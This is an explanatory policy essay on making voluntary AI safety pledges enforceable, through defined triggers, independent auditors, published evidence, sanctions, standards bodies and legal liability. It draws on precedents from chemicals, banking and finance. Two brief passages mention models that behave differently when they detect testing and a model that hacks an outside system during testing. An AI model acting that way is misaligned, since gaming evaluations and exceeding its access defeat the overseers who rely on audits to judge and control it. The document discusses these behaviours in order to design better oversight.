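A deadline can be a calendar date, a repeating interval or an event such as a release. A calendar date is easiest to check, but it works only once. An interval renews the duty, but a company might release a powerful model the week after one audit and face no further check for months. A deadline tied to release follows the risk more closely, though it gives the company a reason to call its release a "preview" or a "limited trial".

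Combining event-based and calendar-based deadlines usually works best, for example by requiring an audit before every release and at least every six months. The drafter should then define "release" and consider whether to include use by the company's own staff, since a model can do damage before any customer sees it.

A pledge should also set a date for finishing the work, not just for starting it. Faisal found that none of the accord's December deadlines is for putting the safeguards fully into practice. A company can meet every deadline in a schedule like that and still have its safeguards "in progress" years later.

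### 5. Say what evidence the company will publish and what it may withhold

Companies' reporting options range from publishing everything to sending a private report to the board. Full publication lets anyone check the work, but it might give attackers a list of weaknesses. A private report reduces that risk and encourages frankness, but outsiders learn only that the report exists.

A public summary with limited exceptions is a reasonable compromise. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories would let companies remove material for a limited time to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The time limit is useful because details of a security flaw are dangerous before the company fixes it but often harmless a year later.

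The drafter also has to say who decides what to remove. If the company decides, it may remove embarrassing findings by claiming they are commercially sensitive. It would be better for the verifier to decide after hearing the company's objections, and to mark each omission with a reason.

A summary should state both what the verifier examined and what it didn't. Desai gives the example of an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. If the pledge doesn't require a statement of scope, the mistake may go unnoticed until something goes wrong in a part that nobody tested.

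### 6. Name the verifier and its access

The verifier could be a commercial audit firm, a nonprofit evaluator or a government institute. Commercial firms can hire staff quickly and have experience with controls and records, but they depend on their clients. Nonprofits may be freer to criticise, but they are few and need funding. Government institutes can handle secret information, though their independence depends on the government.

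Desai argues that neither technical evaluators nor professional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. The pledge could therefore require both kinds of expertise, instead of letting a company choose an "auditor or evaluator", as the accord does.

If a pledge doesn't specify auditors' qualifications, the cheapest and most agreeable auditor has an advantage. The Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Its writer, like Desai, would gain from such rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns of a worse result, in which a poorly designed system of outside assessment protects AI companies more than it protects people. A company with a weak but favourable audit could deflect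 criticism more easily than one with no audit.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter has the most complete set of conditions to copy. Its signatories want evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no payment contingent on their findings. They also want several evaluators at each company, protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. The last two are easy to forget, but without them a formally independent evaluator can still fear being sued or losing next year's contract.

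The letter sets the standard for access at what the company's own senior staff would have if they were doing a comparable assessment, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties. This wording is clever because the drafter doesn't need to predict which tools or records will exist in two years. It also makes a refusal easy to describe, because whether a senior employee could see the file is a yes-or-no question.

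### 7. State what follows a breach

A company that breaks the pledge could face publicity, a delay to its product, suspension from the pledge, a payment or a lawsuit. The drafter's most important task is to settle the consequence before anyone knows which company will suffer it. After a breach, the company at fault will argue that it was minor, and the other signatories may agree because they could be next.

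If the only penalty for breaking a pledge is permanent expulsion, the other signatories will hesitate to use it over a report that is two weeks late. A sensible clause gives companies a short period to correct small failures and keeps heavier penalties for serious or repeated ones.

The clause also needs someone to declare the breach. After the signing, Trump said he would name a person to oversee the accord, Rugaber and colleagues reported, but an overseer can do little if the pledge gives them no power to act.

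One useful consequence of breaking a commitment is a hold, under which the company can't release a model until it has done what it promised. A hold is proportionate because it ends when the company fixes the problem. Outsiders can also see when a company ignores the hold, since releases of major models are public.

### 8. Write an amendment clause

If a pledge has no amendment clause, companies change their behaviour or announce a new policy anyway, as several have done with their own frameworks. An amendment clause can either let each company change its promise after giving notice or require the signatories to agree to the change.

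If a company can change its commitment just by giving notice, it can respond faster to new evidence, but it can also raise a threshold as soon as its model gets near it. Requiring the signatories to agree on changes stops a company from doing this alone. However, one signatory could block a sensible update if the vote must be unanimous, and competitors could still agree to relax a rule that has become inconvenient for all of them.

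Whichever route the drafter chooses, the clause should require the companies to publish the old and new wording side by side, with reasons, some weeks before the change takes effect. It should also say that no change applies to a model already under assessment. The second rule is probably more valuable, because it removes the companies' strongest incentive to change the text. The accord provides for regular meetings but sets no procedure for changing its terms.

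### Redrafting the accord's auditor clause

The accord's third layer is a good candidate to write in checkable form. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes it as saying that each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator".

The version below is illustrative. No company has agreed to it, and its panel, fund, annex, numbers and dates are all invented.

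> (a) Each company, including its subsidiaries and successors, shall have an independent auditor assess its safety controls before each release of a frontier model, and at least every six months. The chief executive is responsible for compliance. The auditor shall complete the first assessment by 30 June 2027. (b) "Frontier model" means a model that matches or exceeds the company's most capable released model on the tests in Annex A. "Release" means giving access to the public, to any customer, or to more than 200 of the company's own staff. (c) The company shall propose three auditors from the Audit Panel's list, and the panel shall choose one. The signatories appoint two of the panel's five members, and the national standards agency appoints three. The panel shall pay the auditor from a fund that all signatories pay into. An auditor shall not assess controls that it helped to design, or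 do other business with the company within two years of the assessment. (d) The auditor shall judge whether the controls are strong enough to prevent the failures listed in Annex A, and whether they work in practice. For at least 30 days, the company shall give the auditor the access that its own senior risk assessors have, including the model without its safeguards, all test records, and private interviews with staff. (e) The auditor shall publish a summary within 20 days of completing the assessment, and before any release. The summary shall state what the auditor tested, what it could not test, and each serious finding. The auditor may omit details that would endanger security, privacy or trade secrets, but shall mark each omission, give the reason, and reconsider it after 12 months. (f) The company shall not release a model while a serious finding remains open. A finding is serious if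 the weakness could lead to deaths, theft of the model, or unauthorised access to outside systems. Only the auditor may close a finding, after a new test. If the model is already in use, the company shall fix the weakness within 30 days or withdraw the model. The panel shall settle any dispute within 14 days. (g) If a company breaks this clause, the panel shall announce the breach within seven days and suspend the company from the pledge until an auditor confirms that it has put the matter right. (h) The signatories shall review this clause every October. A change requires a two-thirds vote and 60 days' public notice with reasons, and does not apply to an assessment already under way.

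The table compares this text with the auditor clause as the companies signed it, together with the deadlines they accepted in December.

| Step | Accord and December deadlines | Illustrative redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Each company | Each company and its subsidiaries, through the chief executive |
| Observable act | Hire an auditor, who checks that controls run "as intended" | Have an auditor assess both the design and the working of the controls |
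| Trigger | None | A release, including wide use by staff |
| Date | Hire by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing | Before each release and every six months |
| Evidence | Reports to a board committee | Public summary within 20 days and before release |
| Verifier and access | Apparently the company's own choice, with no defined access | Panel's choice from three names, with the access of senior staff |
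| Consequence | None | Hold on release, public notice and suspension |
| Amendment | Regular meetings, with no procedure | Yearly review, public notice and a two-thirds vote |

The accord's clause passes the first step and, since December, half of the fourth. It arguably passes the second too, because outsiders can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, although hiring one doesn't ensure a good audit.

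The most useful change in the redraft is probably the requirement to publish a summary before release. If a company launches a model without one, anyone can see that it broke its promise, with no need for a leak or an investigation. Asking whether the controls are strong enough, and not just whether they run "as intended", is probably almost as useful.

The redraft also has weaknesses. A model can hack an outside system during testing, before 200 employees have access to the model, and an audit tied to release would come too late. The six-monthly assessment might not catch the weak test environment. A drafter worried mainly about such incidents should add a trigger that applies before testing begins.

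There could also be too few auditors. If the accord's six companies each made four releases a year, they would need 24 assessments. A team that spends 30 days on each could do twelve at most, so the system would need two teams even if the releases were evenly spaced. But companies often launch models within days of a rival, so a queue would form, and the companies at the back would blame the audit rule for their lost sales.

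Because the definition of a frontier model covers any model that matches the company's best, even a modest update would need a full audit. A company might respond by bundling small improvements into fewer, larger releases, which could make each one riskier. An exemption for minor updates would help, but it would need a definition of "minor".

Some companies would also object to the panel, with good reason. A government that controls appointments could delay a company it dislikes or hurry one it favours through. Letting universities or other countries' institutes appoint some members would reduce this danger but not remove it, and every extra appointing body makes the arrangement harder to agree on.

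### What precision costs

The most immediate drawback of precise wording is that fewer companies will sign. A dated review can help by phasing in the hard parts. Companies could accept the duty to audit now and the hold on release after a year, once they have seen how auditors use the word "serious". A confidential annex can reassure a company that fears losing trade secrets. Neither measure will persuade a company that objects to anyone else delaying its products, and both do little for small developers that can't afford the audit. For these developers, Desai suggests matching the requirements to the risk. In the redraft, that might mean a shorter assessment for companies whose models are well behind the leading ones.

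Precise thresholds also go out of date. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes AI systems as evolving faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them. A test that separates dangerous from harmless models this year may stop doing so next year because every model passes it. Regular reviews of the annex help, and the drafter can add an early one if any model gets close to the maximum score, but a large jump in ability can still happen between reviews. Companies can also use a review to weaken the threshold, which is why the public notice and the reasons matter.

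Another drawback of naming a test in the pledge is that a company may train its model to pass it. Keeping the questions in an annex that only the auditors can see makes this harder, and replacing them at each review makes it harder still, but the company will still know roughly what kind of test to expect. Secret questions also prevent other researchers from pointing out that the test is bad. Some models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently, and neither secrecy nor periodic review fixes this. The redraft partly addresses this by having the auditor judge the controls, with the tests as only one piece of evidence, though two competent auditors might then disagree.

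The last drawback is that a pledge listing exactly how a company guards its models also shows thieves which defences they have to get past. A confidential annex works well here. The public text can commit the company to protecting the model against a named class of attacker, such as organised criminals, while the annex lists the specific measures and the auditor reports whether they are in place. Readers then have to trust the auditor about the details, so the choice of auditor matters even more.

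Companies will be tempted to put more and more into the annex. One safeguard is to publish its table of contents so that outsiders can object to what it covers. The thresholds should stay in the public text, at least in general terms, because outsiders can't recognise a breach if they don't know the limit.

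## Auditors, publication and expulsion: enforcement without a court

If no court or regulator will enforce a pledge, the signatories have to enforce it on each other. Chemical makers, banks and internet companies have all tried versions of this, and researchers have measured a few of the results. One programme seems to have cut accidents sharply without reducing pollution, which suggests that self-policing can work for some promises and fail for others, even within the same group of companies.

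### Why members cheat and careless companies join

The main obstacle is free riding, or enjoying a benefit that others pay for. When several companies sign a safety pledge, the public may trust the whole group a little more. Each signatory gets some of that trust whether or not it does the promised work, and saves money by leaving the work to the others.

A company that looked only at its own finances would keep a promise when c < p × L, where c is the cost of keeping the promise, p is the chance that someone catches a breach, and L is what the company then loses. Suppose proper testing costs $20 million a year and outsiders catch one breach in ten. The loss has to exceed $200 million before keeping the promise is cheaper than breaking it. If audits raise the chance of detection to one in two, a loss of just over $40 million is enough. Public reporting and audits raise p, while sanctions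 raise L. Many executives would keep a promise that fails this test because they care about safety or about what their staff think of them, but a pledge that relies on those motives will work worst at companies where the motives are weak, which are the companies that most need it.

Weak programmes also tend to attract poor performers, a problem economists call adverse selection. A careful company gains little from joining if outsiders can't tell it apart from careless members, while a careless company gains more because it benefits from the other members' reputation. If nobody checks, the members could be worse than the industry as a whole.

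### Public reporting and the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical makers responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. For its first decade or so, the programme didn't require members to have outsiders certify that they followed the codes.

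King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using toxicity-weighted emissions records from roughly 3,600 plants. Heavier polluters were more likely to join. Once the programme was running, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to other plants in the same line of business. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

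A comparison like that can mislead if the firms that joined already had worse pollution trends. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this statistically using data on more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals several years of progress. The estimate depends on how well the correction worked, but two studies with different methods both found no benefit.

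The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, AI companies may keep joint promises to protect their models from theft fairly well, since those models are worth billions of dollars to them. Promises to prevent customers from misusing a model would need much more outside enforcement, because most of the victims would be people outside the company.

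The pollution studies were possible only because American law makes large plants report their toxic releases to a public database. Without that database, the industry could have pointed to its members' falling emissions as proof of success, and few outsiders would have known that non-members were doing better. No equivalent database covers AI companies. They publish reports on their models, but they choose the tests and describe the results in their own terms, so a reader can't easily compare two companies or follow one over several years.

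A joint pledge could fix part of this by requiring every signatory to publish the same few numbers on the same date. These might include the number of serious incidents, the number of days outside testers had with each model before release, and the time the company took to fix each serious finding. Incident counts are flawed because a company that looks harder will find more. The companies would need a shared definition of an incident, and readers would have to treat a count of zero with some suspicion.

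Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the industry should have "a great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Incident reports that go only to officials, such as the White House task force, may help the government respond, but they won't let outsiders compare companies the way the chemical database did.

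### Who selects, pays, scopes and publishes

An outside audit can reveal what a company leaves out of its own reports if the auditor is willing to disclose it. The best evidence on how to make auditors willing comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment conducted with the state regulator and 473 plants. About half kept the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

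Under the usual system, auditors reported many plants as just inside the legal limit when their real emissions were well above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one mattered. A regulator could also punish plants, and measuring smoke from a chimney is much easier than judging the safety of an AI model. Still, auditors in both industries have the same reason to please whoever decides on next year's contract.

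The Global Network Initiative (GNI) more closely resembles an AI pledge. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics, to protect users' privacy and free expression when governments demand data or censorship. Every few years, an independent assessor examines each member company's policies and a sample of real cases. The company chooses the assessor from a GNI-approved list and pays for the assessment. GNI's board, which includes representatives of companies and the other groups, then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to carry out GNI's principles and improve over time.

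In the first three rounds of assessments, GNI's board found that every company had met the "good faith" standard. The members may have behaved well, since companies with something to hide had no need to join, or the standard may be easy to meet. GNI has given outsiders on its board a regular look at how large companies handle government demands, which the 2023 White House and Seoul pledges never did for AI. But its record provides little evidence of what such a board would do about a company that failed.

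| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (2026) | Apparently the company | Apparently the company | Largely the company, because its controls only have to operate "as intended" | A committee of the company's board |
| GNI | The company, from an approved list | The company | GNI, through a common method | GNI's board, and the public in summary |
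| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | The regulator's standard measurements | The regulator |

The question of who pays auditors gets the most attention, partly because credit-rating agencies took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. They would keep industry money away from anyone who defines what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations.

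That separation would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but it needs a neutral funder willing to pay for years. A central fund like Gujarat's would probably be easier for AI companies to set up, and each could pay in according to its size. The redrafted auditor clause also uses a fund of this kind.

Outside evaluators need access as much as money. Companies currently decide whether evaluators see a model, and they grant access one release at a time under a non-disclosure agreement. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want companies to promise both funding and access for several years, including access to models used only internally, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either after a bad report.

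The open letter *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, which Oxfam, Transparency International and other groups wrote with climate standards in mind, adds rules that would suit AI. Auditors should draw on workers and affected communities as well as on the company's own information. Outsiders should be able to read the basis for each decision and appeal against it. The letter also says that industry shouldn't help select a standards body's board members who represent everyone else. An AI standards body could easily break this rule, because many independent experts have worked for the companies, advised them or taken their research grants.

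Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies test each other's models, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Rivals have the skills and computing power, and they wouldn't be seeking a consulting contract. But a rival might exaggerate a flaw to delay a competitor, or overlook one in the hope of the same favour in return. A mixed team with an independent leader would reduce both risks.

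Even an excellent auditor can only report problems, not make a company fix them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." She listed standards of measurement, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require the leading developers to admit outside evaluators. Under a voluntary pledge, the signatories have to impose any duty to fix problems on themselves.

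### Expulsion works only if membership is worth keeping

Signatories can start with mild penalties and save expulsion for members that keep breaking the pledge. The political economist Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), found graduated sanctions in many of the communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. A small first penalty is easy for the group to impose, and the member learns from it that others noticed the breach. For an AI pledge, the steps might be a private warning, a public notice, suspension and finally expulsion.

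Some evidence suggests that a threat of expulsion changes who joins. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four American trade-association programmes, in chemicals, chemical distribution, textiles and forest products. Programmes without explicit sanctions tended to attract firms that polluted more than their peers, and a credible threat of expulsion seemed to prevent this. The finding is suggestive at best, because the sample was very small and the programmes differed in many other ways. It does fit the theory that a company planning to cheat has less reason to join a group that might publicly expel it.

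But the threat of expulsion does not deter a member that wants to leave. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the United Nations convened in 2021, asked banks to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to publish interim targets. It grew to more than 140 banks. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the six largest American banks left, as Republican politicians attacked climate alliances and Donald Trump prepared to return to office. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to relax the requirement to align their lending with a 1.5°C limit on warming. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer anyway, and in October the members voted to close the alliance.

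Political pressure probably explains more of this than strict rules driving members away or weaker rules destroying the group's purpose, since membership had become a liability in the United States and no rule change would have altered that. Loosening an AI safety pledge may likewise fail to keep companies that want to leave for other reasons, and those that stay will then have a weaker pledge.

AI pledges have an advantage here because so few companies sign them. If one of six signatories cheats, the other five will probably hear about it, and each has a large stake in the group's reputation. But with six members, every expulsion removes a large part of the group. If the accord's companies expelled one for skipping its audits, that company would lose some goodwill but keep its models and customers, and it would no longer have to be audited. The remaining five would be competing with a company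 that had lower costs and less oversight than before.

A pledge should keep a suspended company's duties in force and take away benefits instead. The other signatories could stop sharing information about new attacks with it, though that might make everyone less safe. It would be better if large customers or insurers asked for proof of good standing, so that a suspended company would lose business until it fixed the problem. Customers could adopt this requirement independently, which would also avoid some of the antitrust trouble that rivals face when they agree to punish a competitor.

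### A standing body on the FINRA model

A permanent organisation could set the rules, approve auditors and decide on penalties, so that the signatories wouldn't have to negotiate each case among themselves. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed one for AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that writes and enforces rules and licenses professionals under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

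Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the leading AI companies would fund the body Hassabis proposes, but its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The body would use scores on capability tests to decide which models count as frontier models, then examine those models for dangers, working with government laboratories where national security was involved. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, about 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, submission could become a condition of selling a model in the United States.

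Other company leaders wanted something different. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from the first day to block a release. Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, and use access to markets and frontier models to make them comply.

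FINRA differs from a club because American law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join it. A broker therefore can't resign to avoid an investigation and carry on trading. FINRA can fine firms, suspend them and bar individuals from the industry, and the SEC hears appeals against its decisions. An expelled broker loses its whole business, so L in the earlier formula is very large, whereas a company that left a voluntary AI body would lose a certificate.

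Even those powers don't guarantee strict enforcement. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them now and then than to comply properly. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes. It found that FINRA gave no firm its new "restricted" label, meant to warn investors about high-risk firms, in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. FINRA reserves most of its board seats for people from outside the industry, but Nguyen and colleagues note a concern about "composition drift", in which the outsiders gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

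So Hassabis's plan depends heavily on when the voluntary stage ends. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary participation, but said the body needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules, along with independent audits of whether companies met its standards. Without a date or a test for making the rules mandatory, companies could say for years that the evaluations weren't ready.

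### Where the talks stand

Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running within months, ideally "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The Trump administration was soon considering a similar independent regulator, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration.

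In mid-September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. By the end of the month, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

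The government may yet become involved again. In October, Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, might let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation as part of the work on the accord. Clayton used to chair the SEC, which oversees FINRA. As of early December 2026, the authority still appears to be a plan, with no published rules and no members beyond the three companies that proposed it.

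Those three are only half of the accord's signatories. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and asked who would write the rules and whose interests they would protect. The advocacy group ARI similarly argues that companies which might benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write the rules that bind them.

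If the authority opens as planned, it will look more like early Responsible Care than FINRA, because companies will be free to stay out or leave. It could still be useful, since a certification scheme would settle who is qualified to be an auditor, which the accord leaves open. The founders could also make the authority much stronger by letting it publish failed audits without the company's permission, which doesn't require a law. Outsiders could learn a lot about how serious the founders are from whether they allow this.

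### Government testing under unpublished rules

Government testers solve some of these problems because AI companies don't choose or pay them. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release.

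But a tester that is independent of companies can still depend on politicians. Chris Fall, CAISI's director that May, had replaced a former Anthropic employee whom the administration reportedly pushed out after four days. Fall resigned in July, about three months into the job. A company that disliked CAISI's findings might have more success lobbying the White House than arguing with the testers.

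On 2 June President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. They finished it on schedule by 1 August and briefed a group of companies on 4 August. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that the companies had not seen the details before that day. The White House said it would not publish them. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported that participation was voluntary and that Trump's order ruled out any mandatory licence.

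Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, but a source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that officials had not clearly defined either term. Developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. The model is kept in a high-security environment during that time, and the company's own employees reportedly have only limited access to it. If that is right, the framework is stricter in this respect than the accord, which doesn't restrict how a company uses an unreleased model internally.

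Secrecy makes it almost impossible for outsiders to tell whether a company has cooperated. They don't know which models the company should have submitted, so they can't notice when one is missing. If a company announces that its model has "completed government review", customers don't know how long the reviewers tested it or whether they found anything wrong. Smaller developers that weren't at the briefing have to decide whether to join a process whose terms they haven't read. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

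Calling the reviews "voluntary" may also be misleading. In June the government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market, then worked with the company on their security before allowing them back. Any developer thinking of refusing a review will remember this. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". If he is right, companies have a strong reason to cooperate, but the public can't tell whether officials treat them all equally.

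Some of the secrecy is reasonable, for the same reasons a pledge may keep its test questions and most dangerous findings confidential. Nguyen and colleagues suggest sorting results into tiers, with ratings for the public, detailed findings for the company, and classified files on the most dangerous capabilities.

The government could use such a system without revealing anything that would help an attacker. It could publish its definition of a covered model, the name of each model it reviewed, the dates of each review, and whether the developer fixed every serious problem before release. Unless its agreement with the government forbids it, a company could publish most of this about its own models now, and a joint pledge could require companies to do so.

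## When the law can enforce a voluntary promise

Usually nobody can sue a company just for breaking a joint pledge. But a pledge is also a public statement, and a company can be taken to court for misleading customers, investors or governments, even if it made the statement voluntarily.

Legal enforcement depends heavily on whether a company's statement is about the future or the past. "We will hire an auditor by 31 December" isn't false when the company says it, unless the company never meant to hire one. If the company then misses the date, courts don't automatically treat the broken promise as a lie. "We have hired an auditor" is already true or false when the company says it. A drafter who wants legal recourse should therefore require each signatory to report every year on what it has done, because a false report is much easier to take to court than a missed deadline.

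### Four existing routes to court

The table describes American law, where most of the relevant companies and lawsuits are.

| Route | What the claimant must show | Who can sue | Remedy | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practices | A statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC); under state laws, attorneys general and often consumers | Orders to stop, and sometimes penalties or refunds | Officials may not want to act, and customers may not care how a company tests its models |
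| Securities fraud | A false statement of an important fact, made knowingly or recklessly, that cost investors money | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Damages and fines | A breach may not lower the share price |
| Contract and reliance | A definite promise to the claimant, who gave something in return or reasonably relied on it | Whoever received the promise | Damages, or occasionally an order to perform | A pledge to the world is rarely a promise to anyone in particular |
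| Government purchasing | A breach of a term in a government contract, or a false claim for payment under it | The government, and whistleblowers on its behalf | Cancellation, exclusion from future contracts, triple damages | Officials may keep buying anyway |

Privacy policies are the best precedent for deceptive-practice claims about AI pledges. No general federal law required American websites to publish a privacy policy, but when companies published false ones, the FTC used section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices, against them. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. The settlement put Facebook under a formal order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of breaking that order.

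The first settlement involved no fine, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away one of the agency's main ways of recovering consumers' money. So an AI company that misdescribed its safety work would probably get an order first and face serious penalties only if it did it again. The FTC would also have to choose to bring the case, and Trump left the agency off his list of those that could deal with misuse of AI. State attorneys general have similar laws and are more eager to use them.

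Securities law protects investors, whose interests may differ from the public's. If a company skips a safety test and releases its model a month early, its share price might rise, and shareholders who made money have nothing to sue over. The law is more useful after an accident, when the price falls and investors look for earlier statements that were false. It is also stronger when a company first sells shares to the public, because investors can sue over a false statement in the registration document without proving that the company lied on purpose, and the usual legal protection for forecasts doesn't apply. Anthropic filed an amended registration document in November 2026, so any description of its safety practices in that document carries more legal risk than the same words on its blog.

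Contract law is less likely to make a voluntary promise enforceable. After Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA, passengers sued over the privacy policy on its website. In 2004 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed the contract claim, partly because the policy was a general statement and the passengers hadn't claimed to have read it. An ordinary ChatGPT user who has never read the Seoul commitments would have the same difficulty. A claim based on the user's own dealings with a company is somewhat stronger. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) describes one, in which a Californian argued that OpenAI had an implied contract with users to safeguard the personal information they gave it.

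A large business customer can copy the pledge into its purchase contract instead of relying on implication. Governments can do the same, and the US government can also use the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket-engine maker, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity terms in federal contracts. Whistleblower suits are well suited to AI safety because staff are often the only people who know that a company skipped a test. But the broken term has to matter to the government's decision to pay. If an agency learns of the breach and keeps paying because it needs the model, the claim gets much weaker.

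OpenAI began as a charity, so unlike most signatories it also has a charitable mission that states can enforce. According to MLex (2025), the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI's board in September 2025 that this mission required it to ensure the safe deployment of AI, and that their offices would enforce this.

### Puffery, or why vague promises are safe in court

Courts don't let people sue for fraud over puffery, meaning claims so vague or aspirational that no reasonable person would rely on them. A café's claim to serve the best coffee in the world is puffery. The same rule applies to statements about ethics and safety.

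In 2017, a federal appeals court sided with Hewlett-Packard in a lawsuit over its code of ethics. The company had promoted the code to investors while its chief executive, Mark Hurd, was breaking it. After Hurd resigned and the share price fell, a pension fund sued. The court described the code as "inherently aspirational" and held that publishing such a code didn't amount to claiming that every executive obeyed it.

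The coal company Massey Energy did worse because its claims were more specific. In 2010 an explosion at one of its West Virginia mines killed 29 people. Massey had told investors that safety came first and had published an accident rate that it presented as better than the industry's. Investors argued that the rate was false. In 2012 a federal judge refused to dismiss their case, which later settled for $265 million. No jury decided whether Massey had lied, but the published rate gave investors a specific claim to challenge.

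The White House accord's promise of "robust" controls resembles Hewlett-Packard's code. A court would probably dismiss a claim based on it because the text doesn't define "robust". A statement that an independent auditor tested the controls in March and found no serious weakness is much more like Massey's accident rate. Trump's description of the accord as "morally binding" might even help the signatories, since their lawyers could argue that he had warned everyone not to expect it to be legally enforceable.

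Legal enforcement gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that publishes exact figures takes a legal risk that a company publishing slogans avoids, even if the first is more careful. A pledge can reduce this problem by requiring the same figures from every signatory, so that no company gains protection by being vaguer than the rest.

### Nike's letters and California's wide definition of advertising

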